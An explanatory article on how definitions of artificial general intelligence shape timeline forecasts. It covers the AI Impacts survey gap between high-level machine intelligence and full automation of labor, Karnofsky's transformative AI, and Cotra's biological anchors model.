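# Definitions of artificial general intelligence and how to divide the concept for timeline forecasts

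## What a forecast of AGI needs from a definition

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that matches or exceeds human beings across a wide range of tasks. Researchers have never agreed how wide that range must be, or which human beings to compare the machine with, so the term covers several possible events that could happen years or decades apart. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organization RAND, reports that some heads of AI companies expect AGI within one to four years. It also cites a large survey of AI researchers that gave a middle estimate of 2047 under one definition of human-level AI and 2116 under another. Such dates mean little unless the forecast specifies which event it is predicting.

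### Where the term came from

Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, suggested the term "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) around 2002 as a book title. The researchers Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a collection about AI with broad abilities, at the human level and beyond, and Goertzel had emailed friends for ideas because he thought the working title, "Real AI", was too controversial. In *Who coined the term "AGI"?*, Goertzel recalls that he did not love the phrase but liked the alternatives less. One alternative, "Strong AI", implied that existing programs were weak, which seemed unfair to a chess computer like Deep Blue, and philosophers already used it for a thesis about whether machines have minds. Goertzel later learned that Mark Gubrud, a researcher in Maryland, had used "artificial general intelligence" in a 1997 article on future technology and its risks.

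Most AI research at the time of Goertzel and Pennachin's *Artificial General Intelligence* (November 2006, copyright 2007) produced programs with no ability outside a specialty such as chess or medical diagnosis. Pennachin and Goertzel called this "narrow AI" in the book's opening chapter, *Contemporary Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence*. By AGI they meant a program that could solve complex problems in many domains, controlled itself, and had its own worries and feelings. They also wanted it to get better at new kinds of problems with experience. They set no threshold for counting a program as AGI. In a later volume, Wang and Goertzel treated the precise definition as one of the field's research questions.

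When every working program was narrow, the word "general" only had to give researchers a direction, so it didn't need a precise threshold. The policy researcher Helen Toner, who argued in 2026 for retiring the term AGI, grants that it did this well while real systems were far from any version of AGI. A forecast, however, needs a threshold for when AGI has been reached.

A forecaster who says exactly what she means by AGI has made a claim that other people can check, even if they use the term differently. Pei Wang's online introduction to the field, *Artificial General Intelligence* (2007, last updated February 2026), therefore seems to go too far in concluding from the lack of consensus that any claim that AGI will arrive in a certain year is only a personal opinion.

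### The choices inside a definition

The best-known definition today comes from OpenAI's 2018 charter: "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* uses "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", with no mention of work or autonomy. The researcher François Chollet bases his definition on learning, and ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Series*, which describes a family of AI tests built on his ideas, calls AGI a system that can "match the learning efficiency of humans". Toner's own collection includes a definition from Google DeepMind that requires matching humans at most cognitive tasks, and one from Demis Hassabis, who runs the company, that requires all the cognitive capabilities humans have. Systems that meet these last two definitions could arrive many years apart.

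Short definitions like these leave a lot unstated. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, finds at least three unstated choices in the phrase "better than the average human at cognitive tasks": which humans, which tasks, and under what conditions of access and effort. Other definitions contain more unstated choices than this one.

Definitions of AGI differ in which humans they compare the machine with. Nick Bostrom's surveys of experts used a typical human. "A Definition of AGI", which borrows its method from psychological testing, uses a well-educated adult. Some forecasting models use the best human experts and call the standard top-human-expert-dominating AI, or TED-AI. OpenAI's charter refers only to "humans". The choice matters more for some tasks than for others. The average adult cannot draft contracts, so a machine that drafts them better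 than the average adult has not achieved much, and anyone interested in the future of law firms will want a comparison with lawyers.

A definition also needs to specify whether AGI must be able to do all tasks or only most of them. If it requires all tasks, the forecast date depends on whichever task turns out to be hardest. A system could meet a "most tasks" definition even if some of its weaknesses never went away, but the definition would need to specify whether "most" is measured by number of tasks, hours of work or total wages. A machine could pass the halfway mark on one of these measures long before the others.

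A related choice is whether to include physical work. "Cognitive tasks" excludes at least the manual parts of plumbing and nursing. "Economically valuable work" includes them on a plain reading, so a forecaster who uses the charter's definition needs a view about robots.

Definitions rarely specify whether one system must do everything. Pennachin and Goertzel wanted general and specialized abilities working together in a unified way. But a few thousand specialized programs might together outperform people at most paid work without any one of them being general, and the plural "systems" in OpenAI's charter seems to allow for that. The line between one system and many is also less clear than it was. Musser points out in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* (*Scientific American*, September 2026) that the large language models behind chatbots now call on other software to cover their weak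 spots. Whoever writes the definition decides whether a model and its tools count as one system.

Cost and reliability get less attention than they deserve. A machine that can do an accountant's work but costs ten times an accountant's salary will not replace the accountant. The 2047 estimate in the survey of researchers referred to machines that do every task both better and more cheaply than human workers, while the definition in OpenAI's charter does not mention cost. On reliability, Wang warns that people often credit a system with an ability after one successful demonstration. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, reports the length of tasks that a model can complete half the time. That is a sensible way to track progress, but few employers would keep a bookkeeper who got half the accounts wrong. A forecaster who requires 99% reliability will predict a later date than one who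 requires 50%.

The deepest division among definitions is between those based on performance and those based on learning. ARC Prize accepts automating most valuable work as a useful goal but rejects it as a measure of intelligence. It argues that skill depends on prior knowledge and practice, so a developer with enough training data can build a system that is highly skilled at a known task but can't cope with an unknown one. It would instead measure how efficiently a system acquires skills it was not prepared for. The paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) scores this by counting the moves a person or program needs to solve an unfamiliar game-like environment on first contact. A system beats the test if it needs no more moves than the human baseline, averaged over environments it has never seen.

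A system could meet one definition without meeting the other. One trained separately for every existing occupation might meet the definition in OpenAI's charter and still learn slowly, while a very quick learner with no training might meet Chollet's before it could do anybody's job. Jasmine Sun, in *agi (disambiguation)*, a short history of the term, is sympathetic to Chollet's philosophy but doubts that his visual puzzles are a better test, since most jobs also require initiative and dealing with other people. Forecasters probably don't need to choose between the two definitions. Performance is relevant to predicting next decade's payrolls, and learning is relevant to predicting whether AI will cope with problems its makers did not foresee.

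Aguilera Briones tested one claim against several definitions of AGI. The claim was that current AI systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. It could be established under a definition based on task performance, but was not established under definitions based on learning efficiency, a human-style profile of mental abilities, or a ladder of levels. Under the economic definition, it couldn't be judged without data on whether AI was replacing workers. One person chose the definitions and did all the scoring, and the evidence on AI systems dates from 2024 and 2025, so the individual verdicts deserve little weight by now. The disagreement among them is harder to dismiss, because it arose from the definitions measuring different things.

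### Capability, deployment, transformation

Even a definition that settles all of these choices leaves open what has to happen to the system before AGI counts as having arrived. Sarma and colleagues separate three stages. *Capability* begins when a system with the ability first exists, probably inside the company that built it. *Deployment* begins when widely used products or workflows incorporate the ability. *Transformation* begins when the effects on productivity, employment or the balance of power between states become measurable at a significant scale. The researchers disclose that language models drafted most of their text under their direction, and that they checked it, but the scheme is simple enough to judge on its merits.

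Computer scientists mostly forecast capability, while economists mostly forecast transformation. In one of the review's examples, a researcher predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist predicts no major effect on labor until 2045. Both could be right, even though their forecasts would look like a fifteen-year disagreement in a headline.

The length of time between the stages is an empirical matter that a definition cannot settle. The usual precedent is electricity, which raised productivity across American manufacturing two to four decades after factories first adopted it. Sarma and colleagues qualify the comparison with three points that suggest shorter gaps for AI: software spreads over existing networks, ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months, and a sufficiently capable AI might help with its own rollout. The user count is weaker evidence than it looks, though, because signing up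 for a chatbot is much easier than reorganizing a factory around one, and reorganizing factories is what took decades with electricity.

The stage a forecast covers also affects how people can use it. A system able to assist a serious cyberattack is dangerous from the day it exists, so a security agency has to watch capability, while an education ministry can wait for signs in the labor market. In RAND's 2024 wargames about AGI, participants' policy recommendations varied dramatically with how they defined AGI and how much time they believed they had.

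### How to read a forecast

Most forecasters spread their probability over many years. Their *median date* is the date by which they think there is a 50% chance that the event will have happened. A forecaster with a median of 2035 may also think there is a 10% chance that the event happens in 2028 and a 20% chance that it never happens.

A *conditional forecast* predicts what will happen if some condition holds. Sarma and colleagues want more of these, because a government can't learn from a single 20% forecast of some event whether a policy would change the odds, but it could by comparing a forecast with the policy to one without it. Conditional forecasts can also mislead a hasty reader, since a headline could accurately report either a conditional or an unconditional median. If a forecaster gives AGI a 60% chance of arriving by 2100, her median *on condition that it arrives by 2100* is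 the date by which she gives it a 30% chance of having arrived, which is half of 60%. Her unconditional median is the date by which she gives it a 50% chance, and that might be decades later.

*Resolution criteria* are the written rules that decide whether a forecast event has happened. Websites that collect and score predictions need them because a referee cannot check the statement "AGI has arrived." The rules have to name particular tests or observable facts, which replaces the broad idea with a narrower one. Sarma and colleagues think this probably makes the dates on such sites earlier than the dates in expert surveys, because a narrower target is easier to hit. That holds when the rules drop requirements, but it need not hold when they require one system to pass several tests.

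### One set of beliefs, several dates

An imaginary forecaster expects AI to match human professionals at programming in 2026, at accounting in 2028, at scientific research in 2031, at learning an unfamiliar office job in 2036, and at household repairs in 2045. Only the repairs are physical. We first assume her dates are certain.

If AGI means most of these five abilities, the forecaster will say 2031, when she expects AI to have three of them. She will say 2036 if it means all the cognitive abilities, and 2045 if it means all five. Her answers span fourteen years only because the definition changes. Without their definitions, they would look like forecasts from three people who disagree.

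Applying OpenAI's "most economically valuable work" also requires knowing how much each kind of work earns. The answer is 2028 if programming and accounting together make up more than half of wages, and 2045 if repairs alone do. A definition based on learning would depend only on the unfamiliar job and give 2036, whatever happened to the other four.

Forecasters can also disagree while giving the same date. Suppose a colleague also says 2036, but means *most* of the abilities. The two forecasts would be five years apart if they used the same definition.

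Two abilities might each have a 50% chance of arriving by 2035. If they are independent, so that learning when one arrives doesn't change the odds for the other, the chance that AI has both by 2035 is 0.5 × 0.5, or 25%. The median date for having both is then later than 2035. It falls when each ability's chance reaches about 71%, since 0.71 × 0.71 is roughly 0.5. If the two always arrive together, perhaps because one breakthrough delivers both, the chance of having both by 2035 is 50% and the median stays at 2035.

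More requirements make the effect stronger. With five independent abilities at 50% each, the chance of having all five is about 3%, and each would have to reach about 87% for the chance of having all five to reach 50%. The median date for a definition that requires every ability can therefore be later than the median for any single ability, and it can never be earlier than the median for the slowest one. A definition that requires only most of the abilities is much easier to meet. With the same five abilities at 50% each, the chance of having at least three is 50%.

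The arrival dates of different abilities are presumably partly correlated. Faster chips and better training methods tend to improve many abilities at once, while robot hands may be delayed by separate problems. A forecaster who gives a date for each ability therefore hasn't given a date for the whole set unless she also says how closely she expects the arrivals to be linked.

### Jaggedness

All this would be a minor problem if the abilities arrived at about the same time. If the imaginary forecaster's five dates had run from 2034 to 2036, her choice of definition could have changed her answer by at most two years. People used to have some reason to expect this. Toner describes the old picture as a smooth climb, from mouse to chimpanzee to human or from preschooler to PhD graduate, in which AI would meet every definition of AGI at roughly the same time.

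AI's abilities have instead been *jagged*, meaning far above human level at some tasks and below it at others, in a pattern we would not expect from our experience with people. Sun's example is that AI discovered new proteins before it could count the letter r in "strawberry". In the psychological tests that Aguilera Briones reports, AI systems did well on tasks that drew on stored knowledge but very badly at forming long-term memories, a combination that would be medically unusual in a person.

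Part of the explanation may be that human intelligence is the standard of comparison. Pennachin and Goertzel remarked in their opening chapter that it is "not all that general" either. Evolution made people quick at seeing, moving and dealing with one another, but slow at abstract probability. Machines have a different history and different strengths, so there was never a strong reason to expect them to reach the human level in every ability at once.

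Toner infers from the jaggedness of AI abilities that the gaps between definitions are likely to be big. But the time between AI meeting one definition and the next depends on the pace of progress as well as on how uneven its abilities are. If progress were fast enough, for instance because AI systems had taken over much of AI research, even a severe weakness might last only a few months, and AI would meet the definitions in quick succession.

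So far, differences between definitions have also meant large differences in when AGI arrives. Toner lists serious claims, made in April 2025, December 2025 and February 2026, that AGI had already been achieved. The people making them used definitions that current systems met. In the same months, others said AGI was still a decade or more away.

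## High-level machine intelligence and full automation of labor in surveys of AI researchers

Forecasters who define AGI differently usually differ in other ways, such as what they know and how cautious they are, so comparing their dates reveals little about the effect of the definition. The surveys run by AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, allow a cleaner comparison because respondents are assigned at random to a question about tasks or one about occupations. AI Impacts has asked AI researchers four times since 2016 when machines will outperform people at everything. The two questions look almost equivalent, but in the 2023 survey the answers were 69 years apart.

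### Who answered

Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) report the 2023 survey in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. They collected the names of about 21,800 people who had published in 2022 at any of six leading venues for AI research, and found email addresses for 92% of them. They kept the invitation vague so that people with strong views about the future of AI would not be especially likely to reply, and offered $50 for taking part. They received 2,778 responses, from 15% of the working addresses.

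The earlier surveys were smaller and covered only two conferences, NeurIPS and ICML. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that 352 researchers, 21% of those contacted, answered the 2016 survey. The 2022 survey had 738 respondents. Adding more venues in 2023 probably had little effect on the results, because respondents who had published at the two original conferences gave answers much like everyone else's.

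The surveyed researchers know how AI works, but as far as Grace and colleagues know, they have no special skill at forecasting. Sarma and colleagues add that such surveys may overrepresent researchers who are optimistic about their field. This is a good reason to doubt any particular date, but it doesn't explain a difference between the answers to two questions in the same survey, because respondents were assigned to the questions at random.

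### The two definitions

In 2023, Grace and colleagues collected usable forecasts of *high-level machine intelligence* (HLMI) from 1,714 people. They defined HLMI as achieved "when unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The definition told respondents to ignore anything for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as being accepted as a jury member, and to "think feasibility, not adoption."

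Another 774 people forecast *full automation of labor* (FAOL), which arrives "when all occupations are fully automatable". Their question counted an occupation as fully automatable once unaided machines could do it better and more cheaply than people. It repeated the jury exception and the reminder about feasibility.

Respondents put FAOL much later than HLMI, although on a literal reading of the definitions it should come at the same time or a little earlier. HLMI seems to imply FAOL. An occupation is either one complicated task or a bundle of smaller ones, so machines that beat people at every task should beat them at every occupation. The reverse is less clear, since people also do many tasks that aren't part of any occupation. The FAOL wording may also be slightly easier to satisfy, because it refers to machines that "could be built" for each occupation, while HLMI refers to what machines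 can do.

### How the answers become a date

Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability, such as a 10% chance of HLMI within 5 years, a 50% chance within 20 and a 90% chance within 60. Grace and colleagues fitted a gamma distribution to each person's three points to estimate the probability that person would give for HLMI arriving by any given year. They then averaged these curves. The headline date is the year in which the average probability reaches 50%.

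The headline date, when the average of respondents' probabilities reaches 50%, is different from the date a typical respondent would give. If four respondents out of ten think there is practically no chance of HLMI this century, the other six must average 83% before the average of all ten reaches 50%. A skeptical minority can therefore move the headline date by decades, even if everyone else expects HLMI soon.

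AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* reanalyzes the survey by pooling the answers about tasks and occupations. The most skeptical quarter of the experts gave a probability of 1% or less that either would be feasible to automate in full by 2048. The median expert gave 20% by 2048 and 80% by 2103. From the same survey, a newspaper could use the pooled figures to report that "researchers doubt full automation by 2048" or the HLMI figure to report that "researchers expect human-level AI by 2047". Pooling makes sense if the two questions describe one event, but if they describe different events, the pooled figures don't forecast either one.

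The fitted curves matter most for distant dates. About half of the respondents to the FAOL question gave probabilities for 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, so what they contribute to the average after 2073 comes from the shape of the curve. A gamma curve also eventually approaches 100%, which makes it a poor fit for a respondent who thinks the event might never happen. FAOL dates after 2100 are therefore less reliable than HLMI dates in the 2040s, even before considering how respondents understood the question.

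### The dates in four surveys

The 2022 survey gave 2060 for HLMI and 2164 for FAOL. A year later the dates were 2047 and 2116. (Some accounts give 2059 for HLMI in 2022, which was the original figure before Grace and colleagues made small changes to their code and data cleaning.)

AI Impacts conducted a fourth survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers: uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought*. According to the Hungarian news site Portfolio, in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the HLMI date moved to 2042 and the FAOL date to 2098.

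| Survey | Respondents | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of FAOL | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

The gap has shrunk since 2022, but so has the expected wait for both events. Relative to that wait, the effect of the wording has grown. FAOL was 2.7 times as far away as HLMI in 2016, nearly four times in 2022 and 2023, and slightly more than four times in 2024.

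The proportion is similar at lower probabilities. The 2023 respondents gave HLMI a 10% chance by 2027, four years after the survey, and FAOL a 10% chance by 2037, fourteen years after it.

The fourth survey also has weaknesses. Only 10% of the people invited responded, and the survey team had to remove several hundred responses from people it had invited by mistake. The team also thinks the sample probably includes too few researchers from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at the venues used for recruiting. The answers were already 21 months old when they appeared, a long time in this field. The HLMI date of 2042 is best read as what published researchers thought at the end of 2024.

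### Asking for a year or for a probability

Whether respondents answer in years or probabilities also affects the forecast date, even when the definition stays the same. Half of the 2023 respondents received fixed probabilities of 10%, 50% and 90%, and gave the number of years until HLMI would reach each probability. The other half received fixed years and gave the probability of HLMI by each. Each respondent kept the same format throughout the survey.

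Answers from respondents who were asked for years imply a 50% chance of HLMI by 2040, after 17 years, while answers from those who were asked for probabilities by fixed years imply 2057, after 34 years. The fixed-years format also produced later dates in the 2016 and 2022 surveys. Grace and colleagues don't know which format is more accurate, so they weight them equally, and their published date of 2047 falls between the two.

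Seventeen years is roughly the difference between the HLMI date from 2024 and those from 2016 and 2022, and it is more than the difference between any other two dates in the table. It is also more than the difference Grace and colleagues found between respondents who had studied in different places. Those with undergraduate degrees from Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than the rest. Two surveys with different answer formats are therefore likely to give considerably different dates even if their respondents believe the same things.

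The question format can't explain the gap between HLMI and FAOL, because the researchers asked both questions in both formats. The one mismatch was that the last fixed year was 40 years ahead for HLMI and 50 for FAOL, because of a mistake in the first survey that the researchers kept so that results would stay comparable. That difference seems much too small to account for the gap.

### What could explain the gap

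The HLMI definition covers "every" task, including the work that connects the separate parts of a job. An accountant, for example, prepares returns and checks invoices, but she also has to notice what needs doing and keep track of a client's affairs over years. Respondents could have left this connecting work out when they imagined "every task" and included it when they imagined an occupation. Grace and colleagues agree that the relationship between tasks and occupations is debatable. But to defend both dates under the definition as written, a respondent would have to believe that machines could do each part of every job better and more cheaply than people, including the engineering needed to combine the parts, and still need about seventy years to do whole jobs.

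Grace and colleagues suspect from testing the questions that some people think of physical work when they read "occupations" but not when they read "tasks". The other answers in the survey give this only limited support. Before forecasting FAOL, respondents had to name an existing occupation that they expected to be among the last to become automatable. The most common category was computing and mathematics, with 91 answers, followed by the sciences with 77. Healthcare, which involves a lot of physical work, came third with 56. Management and the arts completed the top five, which included no category of manual trades. In another part of the survey, respondents expected machines to be able to install the wiring in a new house after 17 years, so electrical work doesn't seem to be why they put FAOL a century away.

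Some respondents may have forecast adoption despite the reminder. "Full automation of labor" brings to mind layoffs and licensing boards, which belong to the deployment stage, whereas "machine intelligence" suggests a system in a laboratory. This probably explains part of the 69-year gap in 2023, but it would be hard to attribute the whole gap to it, because even the slow adoption of electricity in factories took much less time.

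The questions also differed in that only respondents forecasting HLMI were told to suppose that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption". A respondent who feared a great war or an economic collapse could leave it out of an HLMI forecast but had to include it in a FAOL forecast. This difference could noticeably lower FAOL probabilities over a century, but it explains the near-term gap less well. FAOL had a 10% chance by 2037, while HLMI had a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047, so its chance by 2037 was somewhere in between. If that chance was about 30%, disruption would have to prevent two out of every three possible arrivals within fourteen years to explain the gap, and few people expect that much disruption.

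Given the survey's other results, the order of the questions is a more promising explanation. Respondents in the FAOL group first estimated when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They then named an occupation they expected to be among the last automated, so they had a hard case in mind when they gave a date for all occupations. Respondents in the HLMI group could read "every task" without picturing a particular task.

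The HLMI date is also nearly inconsistent with the dates for individual tasks, since HLMI can't arrive before AI can do the slowest of them. The 2023 respondents expected AI to prove theorems worthy of the top mathematics journals after 22 years, HLMI to arrive after 24, and AI to solve long-standing open problems in mathematics after 27. The open problems may not make the dates inconsistent, since a machine could outperform human mathematicians without solving what nobody has solved. But HLMI would still arrive only two years after AI could prove the theorems, and by then machines would have to be able to do every other task people do. This suggests that 2047 was too early by the respondents' own standards. It doesn't show that 2116 was right, because none of the 39 specific tasks in the survey had a date more than 27 years away.

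The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz offers a less flattering explanation in *AI Impacts Survey*. He asks whether respondents really expect AI that does everything better than people to exist for generations while human workers keep their jobs, and suspects that they have chosen not to think about it too hard. Each respondent forecast only one of the two events, so any given respondent may not have held both beliefs. But respondents were assigned to the questions at random, so the two groups should have had similar beliefs on average, and his complaint therefore applies to the researchers as a group.

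The changes between surveys support him. From 2022 to 2023, the forecast dates for 32 specific tasks moved earlier by an average of one year, and 11 of them moved later. The date for HLMI moved 13 years earlier and the date for FAOL moved 48 years earlier. ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out between the surveys, but it is strange that they would change the HLMI and FAOL forecasts so much more than the forecasts for individual tasks. Respondents may have had fairly stable views on concrete tasks and only a vague impression of the whole, which a year of exciting news could easily change.

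Carelessness alone can't explain the gap between the HLMI and FAOL dates. It would scatter answers in both directions, but the FAOL date was later in all four surveys, by at least 56 years each time. Something in the FAOL questions must push careless respondents toward later dates, most likely the preceding examples or the associations of the word "occupation". A future survey could separate the two by giving some of the HLMI respondents the same examples first. If their dates moved most of the way to the FAOL dates, the definitions would explain little of the gap.

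Grace and colleagues say they do not know what causes the gap. To the extent that HLMI and FAOL are the same event, they call the difference a framing effect, meaning that people answered differently because of how the question was asked. They also take such effects as evidence that even the average of thousands of answers may be inaccurate. According to Portfolio, the cause was still unclear in the fourth survey, with differences in definitions and wording partly explaining the gap. The 69 years therefore combine the effects of a slightly different definition and a noticeably different set of questions, in unknown proportions, and cannot be read as the time researchers expect to pass between two events.

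Quoting only one of the dates is therefore risky. "AI researchers expect human-level AI by 2047" is accurate if human-level AI means HLMI, but another random group of the same researchers gave a date in the next century for full automation of labor, which sounds just as much like human-level AI. Most people who cite the survey use the HLMI date. It is based on more than twice as many answers and requires less extrapolation, which are decent reasons to prefer it, but neither is a reason to think that its wording captures the researchers' beliefs better.

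### An earlier survey with the same term

An earlier survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, from 2012 and 2013, used "high-level machine intelligence" to mean a machine that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. That target is much easier to reach than the HLMI of the AI Impacts surveys, because the machine only has to match a typical human in most professions, rather than do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

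Under Müller and Bostrom's definition, a machine that did the work of most professions adequately, but at great expense, would count as high-level machine intelligence. It would fail the AI Impacts definition on scope, quality and cost. Attaching Müller and Bostrom's definition to the 2047 date would therefore misrepresent what the 2023 respondents were forecasting. They might well have given an earlier date for "most professions", but they weren't asked about that.

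The two surveys also reached different people. According to *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017), Müller and Bostrom had 170 respondents, of whom only 29 came from a list of the 100 most cited authors in AI. The group most eager to respond was specialists in AGI, who might be expected to lean toward early dates. Müller and Bostrom also asked for the years by which the probability would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. When AI Impacts tried two question formats, this one gave 2040 and the other gave 2057. The 2040 date is therefore the fairer one to compare with Müller and Bostrom's results, though the definitions and respondents still differ.

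## Transformative AI, defined by its effects

Both targets in the AI Impacts surveys describe what machines can do. A forecaster can instead ask how AI will affect the world. *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky, 2016) defined *transformative AI* as AI that "precipitates" a change at least as great as the agricultural or industrial revolution. At the time, Holden Karnofsky led Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organization that planned to make the risks of advanced AI a priority.

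Karnofsky defined transformative AI by its effects because Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker, compared causes by how many people they affect and how deeply. He started from the most significant changes in history and considered whether AI could match them. Whether the AI would be conscious did not matter for this comparison. He also wanted to include AI that lacks too many human abilities to count as AGI. A system that read the scientific literature, proposed hypotheses and designed experiments might speed up technology as much as the Industrial Revolution did, even if it could do little else.

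That definition leaves a lot to judgment, so Karnofsky added a more detailed one, which AI can meet in any of three ways:

- It could do everything human scientists do in developing a technology that goes on to drive such a transition.
- It could do, unaided and at roughly human cost, the work that made up most full-time jobs or more than half of the world's wages in 2016.
- It is itself the main driver of the transition, for instance as a surveillance or weapons technology.

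The test based on jobs and wages is a capability test, because a company's AI could pass it in a laboratory before anyone outside had lost a job. Karnofsky acknowledged that neither definition strictly implies the other, but thought AI that met the detailed one would quite likely meet the rough one too. The most famous definition of AI by its effects therefore relied partly on capabilities from the start.

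Karnofsky gave transformative AI at least a 10% chance of arriving within 20 years (by 2036). He partly supported this with Müller and Bostrom's survey, in which the most cited AI researchers gave a 10% chance of high-level machine intelligence, meaning a machine that can do most human professions, by 2024 (the median answer) or 2034 (the mean). If such a machine would almost certainly be transformative, then transformative AI must be at least about as likely by any given year. But a late date for high-level machine intelligence is little evidence that transformative AI will also be late, because transformative AI could come first. Karnofsky didn't put much weight on the survey because he thought most respondents had answered without much thought.

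### From effects back to a capability

Karnofsky's *Forecasting Transformative AI, Part 1* (2021) described a narrower target, a "process for automating scientific and technological advancement", or PASTA. This is AI that can automate essentially all the human activities needed to speed up science and technology, whether as one system or many working together. Karnofsky chose the term partly to escape the "unnecessary baggage" of debates about AGI, since he thought something narrower than AGI would be enough to make this the most important century in history.

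PASTA is defined as a capability, and Karnofsky made a separate argument about its effects. He reasoned that the scarcity of human minds limits how fast new ideas arrive, and that AI systems able to do research, including research into making more of themselves, would remove that limit. A skeptic can accept that PASTA will exist by 2050 and still deny that an explosion of technology will follow, perhaps because experiments and factories take time. Under the 2016 definition, the same skeptic would have to say that transformative AI will not exist by then.

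The definition of PASTA also doesn't specify how much faster science must go. AI that took over every research job but sped up discovery by only 10% would seem to qualify, even though its effect would be much smaller than that of the Industrial Revolution.

### How biological anchors produced a date

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, set a numerical threshold for the effect of transformative AI so she could use the concept in calculations. The threshold appears in her 2020 draft report, *Forecasting Transformative AI From Biological Anchors*. She explained in a 2021 interview on the AXRP podcast, *Forecasting Transformative AI*, that transformative AI makes economic growth ten times faster, so the world economy would double every two and a half years instead of every 25.

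No one could extrapolate that threshold from existing data, so the calculation instead estimated when somebody could afford to train a model capable of such an effect. Cotra pictured a model able to do almost everything that remote workers do, especially scientific research. This substitute leaves out the time between affording such a model and building it, and between building it and seeing growth accelerate. In his summary for lay readers, Cold Takes' *Forecasting Transformative AI*, Karnofsky accordingly warns that the resulting curve only "roughly" shows the probability that transformative AI exists by a given year.

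The method counts *FLOP*, the basic arithmetic operations that computers perform. *Grokking Bioanchors*, a visual guide from Epoch AI, which researches trends in AI, describes the method as treating computing power as the main bottleneck, so that it can serve as a measurable proxy for progress.

Cotra first estimated how much computation the training would take. She had no direct way to know, so she used several biological comparisons, or anchors, and averaged them by plausibility. The central ones assume a model that performs about as much computation per second as a human brain. The cost of training it is then

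training FLOP = (FLOP to run the model for one second) × (seconds per training example) × (number of examples).

The number of examples rises with model size. The number of seconds per example depends on how long the model must work before anyone can tell whether it did well, and Cotra considered lengths from seconds to years. Her most extreme anchor was all the computation done by animal brains during evolution.

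She then estimated how much computation a developer could afford each year, from trends in the price of chips, the willingness to spend, and *algorithmic progress*, meaning better methods that achieve the same result with less computation. Together these give the growth of *effective compute*. If it grows by a constant factor each year, the wait is

years = log(FLOP needed ÷ FLOP affordable now) ÷ log(yearly growth factor).

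Cotra forecast spending and prices in more detail than assuming a constant growth factor, but the simple formula shows how the target affects the date. If effective compute grows by a factor of 3.6 each year, a target that needs a thousand times more computation arrives only about five years later. Fairly large disagreements about what "transformative" requires can therefore make little difference to the date, as long as they concern the amount of computation and growth continues.

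In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022), Cotra wrote that her report had given about a 15% chance of transformative AI by 2036 and a median of about 2050. The median was sensitive to her assumptions. *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines*, a critique of the forecasts that Karnofsky relied on, lists a median of 2090 under her conservative assumptions and 2040 under her aggressive ones. Cotra had warned in *Draft report on AI timelines*, when she first shared the work, that the numbers were "very much in flux".

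Other people soon combined her result with forecasts of different events. A table by Epoch AI puts five models under a single heading, the probability of "TAI/AGI". They include biological anchors, with a median of 2052, and a model of when engineers could emulate a whole human brain. Their weighted average has a median of 2089, but it is hard to say what event that date refers to, since the models don't all forecast the same one.

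### The 2022 revision

Two years later, Cotra's personal median for transformative AI was about 2040. She gave it a 35% chance of arriving by 2036 and a 60% chance by 2050. She listed the changes that made her dates earlier roughly in order of importance, and the first was a "somewhat lower bar" for transformative AI.

Cotra now thought that AI able to do most of the work in machine learning research and engineering would be enough to count as transformative. Suppose human researchers would need ten years to build AI that can do science in general. With AI that makes AI research ten times faster, they would need one. AI that automates only this one field would therefore change the world almost as soon as AI that can do science in general. She also thought that such a system could get by without learning new skills as efficiently as people do, so it would take less compute to train.

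This part of the change revised the stand-in. AI still counted as transformative if it sped up economic growth, but a less capable system now seemed sufficient to do that. The median for "transformative AI" moved from 2050 to 2040, but the two dates alone don't show how much of the shift came from AI advancing faster than expected and how much from a change in which system counts.

The tenfold speedup is also open to dispute. One commenter on Cotra's update pointed out that AI research needs chips as well as people, and that some of the recent advances she cited had combined fairly simple methods with huge amounts of computation. If chips are the bottleneck, automating the researchers would speed up AI research by much less than ten times, so the lower bar is too low.

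Both of her medians are now mainly of historical interest. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective by the blogger Scott Alexander, credits the report with foreseeing that AI would improve mainly through more computation, but calls its headline date no longer plausible. Cotra had expected effective compute to grow by a factor of about 3.6 a year, and it grew by a factor of about 10.7. Her estimates of spending and chip prices were close, but she made a large error in algorithmic progress, which she put at about 30% a year when it was nearer 200%. She had relied mainly on a study of image recognition, where the easy improvements had already happened, and had acknowledged that she spent the least time on this part.

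The error in the growth rate shifts the forecast by about a decade, even if the definition of "transformative" stays the same. By the formula, multiplying effective compute by a trillion takes about 22 years if it grows by a factor of 3.6 a year, and about 12 years if it grows by a factor of 10.7. Starting in 2020, that puts the date at 2042 or 2032.

### Two thresholds and the time between them

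Tom Davidson, also at Open Philanthropy, built a model in 2023 that treats the arrival of transformative AI as a gradual transition rather than a single step. It has two thresholds: AI that can do 20% of the cognitive tasks in the economy, weighted by economic value, and AI that can do all of them. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, he expected about three years between the two, and significantly superhuman AI within another year.

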